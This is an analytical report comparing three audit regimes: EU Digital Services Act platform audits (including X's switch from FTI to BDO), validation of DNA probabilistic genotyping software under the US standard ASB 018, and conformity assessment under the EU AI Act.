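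Auditors must test the internal controls for every duty. They have to test whether the service actually complies, for instance by experimenting on its algorithms, only if they have reasonable doubts or think such tests necessary. But the regulation's preamble recommends tests for all algorithmic systems, such as automatically collecting data from the live service and trying to defeat its safeguards.

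For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The service complied |
| Positive with comments | The service complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on its benchmarks |
| Negative | The service did not comply |

A single negative conclusion makes the overall audit opinion negative. Each conclusion needs "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. An auditor who can't reach that level must explain why, and accountants call the result a disclaimer of opinion. The service has three months to publish the report, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It also publishes a response to the auditor's recommendations, which it may reject if it gives reasons.

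The weakest part of this design is probably the requirement that auditors base their criteria on the service's own benchmarks. Facebook, for example, takes a "timely" response to a user's complaint to mean one within 72 hours. An auditor could check whether Facebook met that limit without asking whether the law allows that long. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel argues that benchmarks can only provide a way to measure compliance, and that auditors must still decide what the law requires. The regulation partly supports this, since it requires auditors to assess whether a service's safety measures are effective. But its preamble says that if an auditor finds that a service complies by its own benchmarks and has remarks about those benchmarks, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". A lax benchmark may therefore lead to a comment rather than a fail.

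### A general standard from accounting

Most auditors have used ISAE 3000, an international standard for giving assurance on anything other than past financial statements. The standard, issued for accountants by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers how to plan the work, gather evidence and report. Because it applies to subjects as different as sustainability reports and social networks, it contains no requirements for age checks or for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

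*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five techniques for gathering evidence under this standard. To check whether users can turn off personalised recommendations, an auditor could inspect the design documents or a sample of the code, observe an employee changing the setting, or ask the engineers how it works. The auditor could also seek confirmation from an outside party, such as a contractor, or "re-perform" the procedure by changing the setting independently.

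These techniques can show that the setting exists and worked on the day it was tested. Financial auditors developed them for ledgers and approval procedures, which mostly stay the same until someone changes them, whereas a recommender system keeps learning from new data.

### What the first audits found

Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024, and the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG had audited 17 of them. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews the conclusions in all 19 reports on assessing and reducing systemic risks. Most conclusions were positive, with or without comments. Only X received any negative conclusions on these duties, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress received disclaimers.

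The auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a service had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not suggest that any particular feature should have had one.

Holznagel, who read most of the first reports, found that EY had largely copied the text of the law as its criteria for Facebook, adding definitions from Facebook's owner, Meta, where they existed. EY's contract with Meta barred EY from interpreting the law. Campaigners had complained that when users of Facebook and Instagram chose recommendations without profiling, the choice did not last. Because EY had not worked out whether the law requires a lasting choice, it did not raise the problem.

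EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated in their reports that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems. This is a major exclusion because the audited services run on recommender systems. The reports did make some benchmarks public, which outsiders can now criticise. Facebook, for instance, treats someone as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the person for 24 hours.

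Auditors were willing to fail platforms on other duties. According to the magazine Compact (2026), which uses KPMG's figures, 11% of conclusions were negative in the first year and 6% in the second. These figures apparently leave out the duties on which auditors withheld judgement, since each year's percentages add up to 100 without them.

According to KPMG, negative conclusions in the second round of audits were most common for content moderation duties, such as handling complaints and dealing with repeat offenders. But the Commission's formal requests for information have mainly concerned systemic risks. Auditors seem to find it easier to fail a platform when the law prescribes a specific procedure.

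### Why auditors withheld conclusions

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. The Commission was investigating the platforms, and EY said it couldn't form an opinion because the investigation might produce significant evidence that Facebook had not complied. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, KPMG and Deloitte, had recommended this approach in a position paper. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if they passed a platform and the Commission later found a breach.

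Disclaiming an opinion on duties under investigation avoids the false assurance of an unfounded pass. But someone else could hold evidence the auditor has not seen about any duty, whether or not it is under investigation. An investigation also gives the auditor grounds to doubt the platform's account, and the regulation calls for more testing when there are reasonable doubts. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip these duties, and points out that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. When auditors do skip them, the Commission loses the audit of a duty it suspects has been breached, perhaps for years if the case goes to appeal.

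### How X replaced a critical auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the industry group's advice. FTI's report, which X published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, summarises 72 findings. FTI concluded that X's assessment of systemic risks was not rigorous enough and that its measures did not reduce them effectively. X relied on users to state their own age, and its compliance department had trouble asserting authority within the company.

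FTI criticized X for treating its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy purely as a safety measure. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and FTI wanted X to assess the risks of leaving them up as well. This is a more substantive point than most auditors made, although many of FTI's other findings also concern missing documents and procedures.

X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round of audits, it hired BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group.

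BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 75 requirements. BDO reached positive conclusions, with or without comments, on 51. For another 14, nothing had happened during the year to trigger the duty, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. It gave no conclusion on the ten requirements under investigation, which included the main duties on systemic risks. BDO said it lacked the documents explaining the Commission's case and the criteria behind it.

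BDO called its overall opinion "negative", although it would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps. Under the regulation, "negative" is supposed to mean that the auditor found at least one breach. X received a negative overall opinion two years running, but for different reasons, first because FTI found breaches and then because BDO withheld judgement.

The two auditors can be compared more directly on the general duty to protect minors, which the Commission was not investigating at X. FTI found X's controls insufficient, and a year later BDO passed X on the same duty. Readers can't tell from the conclusions alone whether X had improved its protections or BDO was more lenient.

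When X replaced FTI with BDO as its auditor, it could easily predict that BDO would withhold judgement on the duties where FTI had been most critical. Such a prediction would be harder if someone other than X chose the auditor. Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself. AliExpress also did so, and some EU rules for other audits require it to stop auditors growing too close to their clients.

### The same duties, different tests

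In a paper presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors tested the same duties on four platforms in the first round. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence to cover the whole period |
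| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without figures | Accepted the age that users state | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, because of the Commission's investigation |
| Target no ads using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

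The ban on profiling minors applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. EY's approach to Facebook and Instagram would miss a 13-year-old who claimed to be 18. Its claim about YouTube might be correct, but readers have no error rate to judge it by. None of the three checks on sensitive data would catch a system that infers someone's illness from innocuous browsing and uses that to target ads.

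Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok got worse conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube got passing conclusions on claims with no published statistics behind them. If this is typical, auditors who are honest about their evidence give their clients worse results and could lose business.

The comparison covers only four reports, and the researchers saw only the public versions. Confidential annexes may describe better tests. The researchers also work on the kind of testing they recommend, so they have an interest in finding the existing methods inadequate. But a public report that omits the error rate gives readers little reason for confidence, whatever is in the annex.

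Documents can also be wrong. The paper cites research that found TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have misunderstood the recommendation system.

### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues therefore propose adding tests with simulated users. The tester turns a legal duty into a measurable question and creates accounts with chosen ages, interests and habits. Bots then use the accounts as instructed and record what the platform shows them.

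Their example tests the ban on profiling minors for advertising. The tester sets up accounts for imaginary users, half aged 14 to 17 and half aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and countries in both groups. Each account first plays videos on a topic such as gaming or fitness to build up a history. The tester then runs the account for up to an hour a day for 20 days and counts the ads that match its interest. If the minors' accounts don't receive significantly fewer of these ads than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

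This rule needs more work, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. If 30% of 200 ads shown to adults match their interests, against 23% of 200 shown to minors, the gap isn't statistically significant, so the rule would find the platform in breach. With 2,000 ads in each group, the same gap would be significant and the rule would clear the platform. Clearing it would also be a mistake, because the law bans all profiling of minors for ads, and a platform could break it while profiling minors less than adults.

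It might be better to compare minors with each other. If 15-year-olds who watch gaming videos see no more gaming ads than 15-year-olds who watch fitness videos, the platform probably isn't using their viewing history to choose ads. On Facebook, however, an auditor would learn little from either comparison, because Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors. It is harder to determine what happens to children who lie about their age.

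The researchers acknowledge other limitations. Testers have to build bots for each platform, the bots don't behave much like real people, and other researchers have found such studies hard to replicate. Simulated users also can't show whether a compliance department has any influence. But the method doesn't depend on the platform's paperwork, and testers could run the same test on several platforms. Auditors wouldn't need new legal powers to use it, since the EU regulation already provides for tests on the live service.

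### The 2026 round and ChatGPT

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the reports available on December 1, when services had not yet published all of them. Most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. This is an improvement on the first round because it gives auditors a benchmark that the platform didn't write.

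FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across the whole site. FTI rejected its argument that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk.

The Commission had opened proceedings against Pornhub and three other pornography sites in May 2025. In March 2026 it reached the preliminary view that all four were failing to protect minors (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). FTI still judged compliance with this duty, further evidence that an investigation doesn't prevent an auditor from reaching a conclusion.

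On August 31, 2026, the Commission added a new kind of service to the tier by designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It also designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives all three until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. The first audited period starts then, and the auditor has up to a year to finish, so ChatGPT's first audit report may not be public until early 2028. OpenAI could release several new models before then.

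It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. An auditor may struggle to separate the risks of a search answer from those of the conversation around it.

### Have the audits changed anything?

No audit finding seems to have led to enforcement in any public case. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, but it had opened that investigation in 2023, before FTI started work. The breaches included shortcomings in X's public repository of advertisements. FTI, the most critical auditor, had found the repository impractical to search but still concluded that X complied with the duty to keep one.

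The Commission has also fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. AliExpress's first auditor, KPMG, had withheld judgement on whether the company met its systemic risk duties. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA, but its short notice does not mention an audit.

Pornhub is the clearest case of an auditor and the Commission agreeing, but the timing doesn't suggest that the audit prompted the investigation. According to Seck and Klotsonis (2025), the pornography platforms published their first risk reports in July 2025, two months after the Commission opened its case. The Commission receives audit reports before the public does and may take them into account, so the reports could have influenced the Commission without outsiders knowing.

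There is also little evidence that the audits changed products. FTI found that X let users avoid profiling in all its recommender systems except the one for conversations. X added the missing option shortly before the audit ended, too late for FTI to test it properly. The audit may well have prompted this, but FTI's summary doesn't establish the cause. X also corrected an internal document on researchers' access to data after FTI examined it. Pornhub, by contrast, still refused to verify ages across its site after FTI's first negative conclusion.

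The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% could mean that platforms fixed faults their auditors had found. But X's change of auditor probably contributed, since BDO reported no breaches and the ten conclusions it withheld don't appear to count in the percentages.

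## An American standard for validating DNA analysis software

American crime laboratories have a standard specifically for software that interprets DNA mixed from several people, whereas platform auditors mostly rely on a general accounting standard. The software's output can help send someone to prison, but a laboratory can comply with the standard without showing that the software is reliable on the samples it will analyse.

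### From a swab to a likelihood ratio

A swab from a gun often picks up DNA from several people. Laboratories examine standard places on the genome, called loci, where people differ a lot. Each person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent, which appear as peaks on a chart. If only one person left the DNA, an analyst can sometimes compare the peaks with a suspect's by hand. In a mixture, it is unclear which peaks came from the same person. There are three ways to pair up four peaks from two people, and the number of combinations grows quickly with more people and more loci.

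Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well each possible combination of DNA profiles explains the chart produced from a sample. The two leading programs in the US are STRmix and TrueAllele. As of March 2025, 91 US laboratories used STRmix, and it had featured in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to its developers' figures cited in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026).

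The software's main output is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the DNA result if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability if an unknown person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 supports the suspect's presence in the sample, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. For example, suppose a clean sample comes from one person, and one in 20 people has the suspect's pair of alleles at a particular locus. If the suspect left the sample, the laboratory is almost certain to see that pair. If a stranger left it, the chance is 1 in 20, so the likelihood ratio is about 20. Three independent loci like this give a ratio of about 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. Real tests use more loci, so the ratio can reach the trillions.

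A ratio of 8,000 doesn't mean that the odds are 8,000 to 1 that the suspect left the DNA. If 16,000 other people could equally well have left it, about two of them would match by chance, and the probability that the suspect left it would be only about one in three. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, filed in support of a defendant, Hausman, Pollock and colleagues (2025) warn that juries find these ratios notoriously hard to understand. They add that an innocent person can get a high ratio if a relative contributed to the mixture, because laboratories often assume that unknown contributors are unrelated.

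The analyst also has to estimate how many people contributed. The usual method starts by counting the peaks at a locus and dividing by two, so six peaks suggest at least three people. But the equipment can produce false peaks and miss faint alleles, and two people who share an allele produce one peak for it instead of two. The estimate therefore depends partly on judgement, and a wrong estimate can change the likelihood ratio.

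### The validated operating range

Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory tests it on mixtures of known people's DNA. This "internal validation" is in addition to the developer's own tests. Jin and colleagues treat internal validation as an audit. It is closest to a first-party audit, because the laboratory is testing its own use of software it bought.

One purpose of the study is to establish the validated operating range, meaning the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown the software performs acceptably. The range can depend on the number of contributors, the total amount of DNA, each contributor's share of it and how degraded it is. The software may still produce a likelihood ratio for a sample outside the range, but the laboratory has no good evidence of how often such ratios are misleading.

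In a hypothetical example, a laboratory tests its software on 50 three-person DNA mixtures, 50 four-person mixtures and 50 five-person mixtures. The software wrongly excludes a true contributor from one of the three-person mixtures, two of the four-person mixtures and 12 of the five-person mixtures. If the laboratory had decided in advance to accept a failure rate of at most 5%, the software's operating range would stop at four people.

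### What ASB 018 requires

A 2009 report by the US National Academy of Sciences found wide-ranging shortcomings in forensic science and called for standards. The *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018, is one of the standards that followed. Its publisher, the Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), is accredited by the American National Standards Institute, which requires an open and balanced process. A subcommittee of OSAC, a separate forensic standards organisation, wrote the first draft.

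The standard tells laboratories to "address" four properties:

| Property | What the laboratory checks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the software gives the expected ratio on simple samples that someone can calculate another way |
| Sensitivity | Whether it supports the presence of people whose DNA is in the sample |
| Specificity | Whether it supports the absence of people whose DNA is not |
| Precision | How much the ratio varies when the software analyses the same data repeatedly |

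The test samples must represent the range of casework for which the laboratory intends to use the software, and must include some poor-quality DNA. The laboratory must also "consider" the effect of overestimating or underestimating the number of contributors. ASB 018 largely leaves the choice of tests and the number of samples to the laboratory, whereas New York City's hiring law prescribes a calculation. The laboratory's own technical leader approves the evidence that the laboratory has complied.

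Compliance can help get DNA evidence into court. In US federal courts, a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough to put before a jury, and one factor is whether standards govern the method. In *United States v. Anderson*, a Pennsylvania case about illegal possession of a gun, TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for the defendant, Hunter Anderson. The trial judge, Brann (2023), admitted the evidence and counted compliance with the relevant standards in its favour.

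To support its claim of compliance, the government had relied on a summary written by Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele and had analysed the data. Anderson disputed parts of the summary. In March 2026, an appeals court upheld the ruling in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026) and left this dispute to cross-examination at trial. But Anderson had pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal, so there was no trial and no jury heard his objections. The vendor's account of its own compliance counted towards admitting the evidence, but compliance was only one of several reasons. The court also relied on published tests of TrueAllele and on five other programs, which had produced similar ratios.

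### Five reports that could pass

To assess the value of compliance, Jin and colleagues searched a repository where US crime laboratories can publish their validation studies. They found five reports, running to more than 280 pages, all on STRmix. Two came from New York City's laboratory (2016 and 2021) and one each from Colorado (2018), Palm Beach County (2019) and the Maryland State Police (2024). Three predate ASB 018, and of the other two, only Maryland's claimed compliance with it.

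The researchers first checked whether each of the five reports could be read as compliant under the most lenient interpretation of every requirement, and all of them could. They then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve at each of five stages of an audit, and found that what the reports described fell short in all five cases.

At the scoping stage, the standard aims to cover the analyst as well as the software. But Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case doesn't know. In New York's 2021 study, analysts counted too few people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software wrongly excluded some true contributors from the undercounted mixtures. Because the standard says "consider", a laboratory can change the assumed number of contributors and note whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without measuring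 how often analysts and software together get the wrong answer.

The second stage is to set expectations. In Maryland's tests, up to 1.3% of results were false positives and up to 16% were false negatives. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had never defined acceptable rates. The standard defines validation as showing that a process meets "predetermined specifications", but it doesn't require the laboratory to set any. The laboratory only has to "address" sensitivity and the other properties. In the invented example, a laboratory could also have described 12 failures out of 50 as expected.

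When it comes to the tests themselves, ASB 018 asks for "sufficient" studies and sets no minimum. On the researchers' lenient reading, two samples could be enough. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures, while New York tested 40 in 2021. To check precision, Maryland used a single four-person sample and New York used eight samples. None of the reports explained why its numbers were large enough. Even if the software had made no mistakes on 17 mixtures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 40 mixtures, the figure would be about 7%. (This treats each mixture as one pass-or-fail test, which is a simplification.)

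All five studies also tested accuracy only on one-person samples, although the standard lists simple two-person mixtures as suitable. This is the opposite of risk-based testing, since the software is least likely to go wrong on one-person samples.

Probably the most serious gap is that none of the five reports used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample. New York's 2016 report said that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado's responded to several false negatives by advising analysts to "exhibit caution". ASB 018 says that validation determines the system's "limitations", but it doesn't define the word or require laboratories to list any. Some reports set a range of likelihood ratios, such as 0.001 to 1,000, that the laboratory would call inconclusive. This screens out weak false positives but not extreme ones.

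The last stage is to communicate the results so that outsiders can check them. New York's 2016 report plotted the likelihood ratios of people who were not in the mixtures. The plots showed several false positives, but the report didn't give their exact values. ASB 018 requires laboratories to document their studies, but only recommends that they do so in a way that lets others reproduce them.

The standard says that the laboratory "shall validate" the software, but doesn't specify which parts of the work the laboratory must do itself. Colorado's report begins with a memo saying that ESR, a developer of STRmix, had submitted the study's summary and data files. If ESR's staff also estimated the number of contributors, the study would show little about how well Colorado's own analysts make that estimate.

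The five reports are a small sample of the about 100 that Jin and colleagues expect exist, and laboratories that publish voluntarily may differ from the rest. The reports have similar language, which the researchers attribute to shared guidelines and a template from STRmix's developers, so other STRmix laboratories may well have the same problems. The study provides no evidence about how laboratories validate TrueAllele.

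An official assessor might also interpret the standard more strictly than the researchers did. They inferred its aims partly from the AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, although the AAFS says that its factsheets aren't meant to interpret standards. Two of the researchers often testify about DNA software. Dan Krane appeared for the defendant in the San Diego case described below, and Nathaniel Adams appeared for Anderson. But anyone can check the main finding by reading the standard, which never requires a pass mark, a minimum number of samples or a list of limits.

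### When a limit kept evidence out

In 2020 San Diego police found a handgun in a car with four occupants, including Francisco Ortiz. The police laboratory's analyst judged that five people had left DNA on it, and the STRmix software gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors, and under the laboratory's manual six-person samples were unsuitable for comparison. In June 2024 a federal judge excluded the evidence because the sample probably came from at least six people (*Order Granting Motion to Exclude DNA Evidence*, FindLaw).

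According to Krane, several loci showed 12 peaks, which implied six or more people. The analyst thought two of the peaks were artefacts. But a mother and daughter had also been in the car, and nobody had told the analyst. A parent and child share at least one allele at every locus, so even the ten peaks the analyst accepted could have come from six people.

The government replied that undercounting contributors makes STRmix more cautious, so a mistake would have favoured Ortiz. The laboratory's own study of five-person mixtures partly supported this argument. Undercounting did produce some false inclusions, but the highest ratio was 539, about a million times smaller than the one in this case. However, nobody had tested what happens when an analyst treats a six-person mixture as a five-person one. The judge also noted that the laboratory would have had no reason to reject six-person samples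 if such results were reliable.

Other courts have reached similar conclusions. In *United States v. Williams* (2019), a California judge excluded results from the program Bullet because the laboratory had validated it for four people and the mixture might have contained five. In *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* (March 2025), a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six relatives had used. The judge cited gaps in the laboratory's capability, according to Hausman and colleagues' summary of the case. The judge also found the evidence irrelevant, because nobody disputed that the family members' DNA was on their own comforter. The government appealed.

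In the same month, however, the New Jersey judge Lemieux (2025) refused to exclude STRmix evidence. Courts often let the jury decide disputes about how an expert applied a sound method.

San Diego's limit was useful because it was specific. Ortiz's lawyers could compare it with the sample, and the government had to explain why results beyond it would still be reliable. If the laboratory had only advised its analysts to be cautious, the lawyers would have had a much weaker basis for a challenge. ASB 018 did not prompt the limit, since the standard came out four years after the laboratory's 2016 validation study. Before 2016, the laboratory had analyzed mixtures of no more than four people because larger ones crashed its computers.

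A limit on the number of contributors also depends on analysts counting them correctly. In a 2018 study of mixtures from 31 laboratories, which the Ortiz ruling cites, analysts undercounted the contributors in 64% of five-person samples and every six-person sample. A sample over the limit will therefore tend to look as if it is within it, and a laboratory that validates its software with the true numbers won't discover this.

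### Flexible wording or minimum tests?

The best argument for flexible wording is that laboratories differ in their approaches, data and protocols, as ASB 018 says, and also in their chemistry and equipment. For example, NYC OCME's *STRmix v 2.7 Probabilistic Genotyping Standard Operating Instructions* (2026) allow the city's laboratory to use the program only on evidence processed with one test kit. A small laboratory that analyses only two-person mixtures would gain little from testing 40 five-person ones. A fixed minimum could also encourage laboratories to stop testing once they reached it, even when their results were worrying.

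Flexible wording makes a standard easier to adopt, but it may make this one too easy to meet. Four of the five reports could pass even though three predate the standard and the fourth doesn't mention it. In the AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ASB 018* (2018), a commenter on a draft complained that the standard did not go far enough because it wasn't retroactive. The final version only advises laboratories to review their earlier studies. Jin and colleagues found no updated versions of the three older reports in the repository, though the laboratories may have done the work without publishing it.

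Complying can still take some effort. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* show that the state's public safety laboratories implemented part of ASB 018 in October 2023 but did not finish until May 2025, with the provisions on documentation coming last.

Jin and colleagues want standards to require each laboratory to state which samples it intends to analyse and what performance it would accept, clearly enough that the software could fail, rather than set one pass mark for every laboratory. They also want standards to specify who does each part of the work and the minimum that counts as doing it, and they want defence lawyers and other outsiders involved in the drafting. These proposals seem right, and some would take very little extra work. For example, a laboratory can write down its intended range and pass mark before it starts without testing any extra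 samples.

Minimum sample sizes are harder to set, but a standard could tie them to the laboratory's own pass mark. A laboratory would need 29 samples with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. A laboratory that handles only two-person mixtures would need only samples of that kind. One that couldn't test enough five-person samples would have to limit the software to mixtures of at most four people, which seems better than using it on mixtures the laboratory has barely tested.

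Stricter rules may be coming. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), an FBI-sponsored group whose guidelines many laboratories follow, has drafted "minimum requirements" for these studies in its *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*. The AAFS Standards Board's *ASB Newsletter* (2025) announced in September that work would begin on revising ASB 018. According to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025), the revised standard will also cover how laboratories develop and verify their protocols for casework. It could therefore require those protocols to include explicit limits, like the rule against six-person samples that was in San Diego's technical manual. The 2020 edition was still on the official registry in December 2025, and the board doesn't appear to have published a replacement since.

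## The EU AI Act's high-risk tier and the standards it depends on

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for, and puts most of its duties on a "high-risk" tier that includes systems for hiring, marking exams and scoring credit. The duties are broad; for example, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and a person must be able to oversee it. The EU is relying on technical standards to turn these duties into requirements that a company can check. Those standards are late, which is one reason the duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, most companies will assess their own systems without an outside auditor.

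### The tiers and the two routes to high risk

The Act bans a few practices. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered AI made to produce realistic nude images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements. Systems in a lighter tier are subject only to transparency requirements, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. The Act imposes almost no requirements on most other software, such as spam filters.

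The Act covers general-purpose models, including large language models, in a separate chapter that wasn't in the 2021 proposal. It regulates these models by their capabilities rather than their use, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act sets out the rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk. One way a system can qualify is by having a use listed in Annex III, which has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

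The other route into the high-risk tier covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the safety law for that product must require an outside assessment. Software that looks for tumours in scans would usually qualify.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the product route. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component under the Omnibus unless its failure would endanger people. For instance, software that learns when a household wants hot water from its gas boiler would normally fall outside the tier, while software that shuts off the boiler's gas after a leak could fall inside it. The Omnibus also took machinery out of this route. The Commission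 must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

### Exemptions for listed uses

A system used for one of the purposes in Annex III can still escape the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it has no material influence on decisions. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Converting CVs into a standard format |
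| It improves the result of work a person has already done | Polishing the wording of a manager's finished report |
| It detects departures from past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly | Flagging that a teacher's marks differ from the usual pattern |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating documents before a caseworker reads them |

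A system cannot qualify for the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, finances or behaviour. Software that ranks job applicants will therefore generally be high-risk, however little weight a recruiter gives the ranking. This avoids a gap in New York City's law, which does not require an audit of the same software if its score counts for slightly less than the interview.

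The provider, which is the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, decides for itself whether an exemption applies. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines would exempt part of a larger system only if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. For example, a provider couldn't split a hiring tool into small "procedural" steps and exempt them all. The draft applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

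A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. Outsiders will therefore be able to find some of the companies that claim to be exempt, which they can't do in New York. But the Omnibus removed the provider's summary of its reasons from the database entry, so a researcher will see which of the four conditions the provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies.

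### How a provider assesses its own system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and handling incidents.

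For most uses in Annex III, the conformity assessment procedure is called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the very short text. A company that has built software to rank job applicants, for example, first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then uses the technical documentation, which describes the design, data and test results, to decide whether the software meets each requirement. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

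If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in the EU database. Nobody outside the company takes part. The people who check the software can be the same people who built it, so the procedure can fall short of a first-party audit.

The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the company described in advance don't count as substantial modifications. This is practical, since nobody could repeat the whole procedure after every weekly update. But it means the software in use may differ a lot from the version the company assessed, as long as it changes in the ways the company predicted.

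### When an outsider has to be involved

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated as competent and independent enough to assess products. Under the AI Act, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence, inspect the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. This is much closer to a third-party audit, although the provider chooses and pays the notified body.

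The European Commission's *Article 43*, read together with the Omnibus, gives the following routes:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system for which such standards are missing, or whose provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
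| System under any of the other seven headings in Annex III | The provider |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law for that product requires, often a notified body |

A public authority sometimes takes the place of the notified body, for instance when a biometric system is meant for the police or immigration authorities.

Under Article 43, notified bodies have no part in assessing systems used in hiring, education, policing or welfare, unless the system is biometric or belongs to a regulated product. Many people nevertheless believe that every high-risk system must pass an external audit. Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies are responsible for evaluating systems in these four areas "through external audits", although elsewhere in the same chapter they correctly limit the role of notified bodies to certain cases.

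The confusion may come from the product route, where outside assessment is one of the conditions for being high-risk. But even there, a notified body isn't always compulsory, because some product laws let manufacturers assess their own goods if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI, as long as they also apply harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

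The CE mark could give buyers false assurance because it appears both on systems that an outside body has examined and on those that only their maker has checked. If a notified body was involved, its identification number appears next to the mark, but few buyers are likely to look for it.

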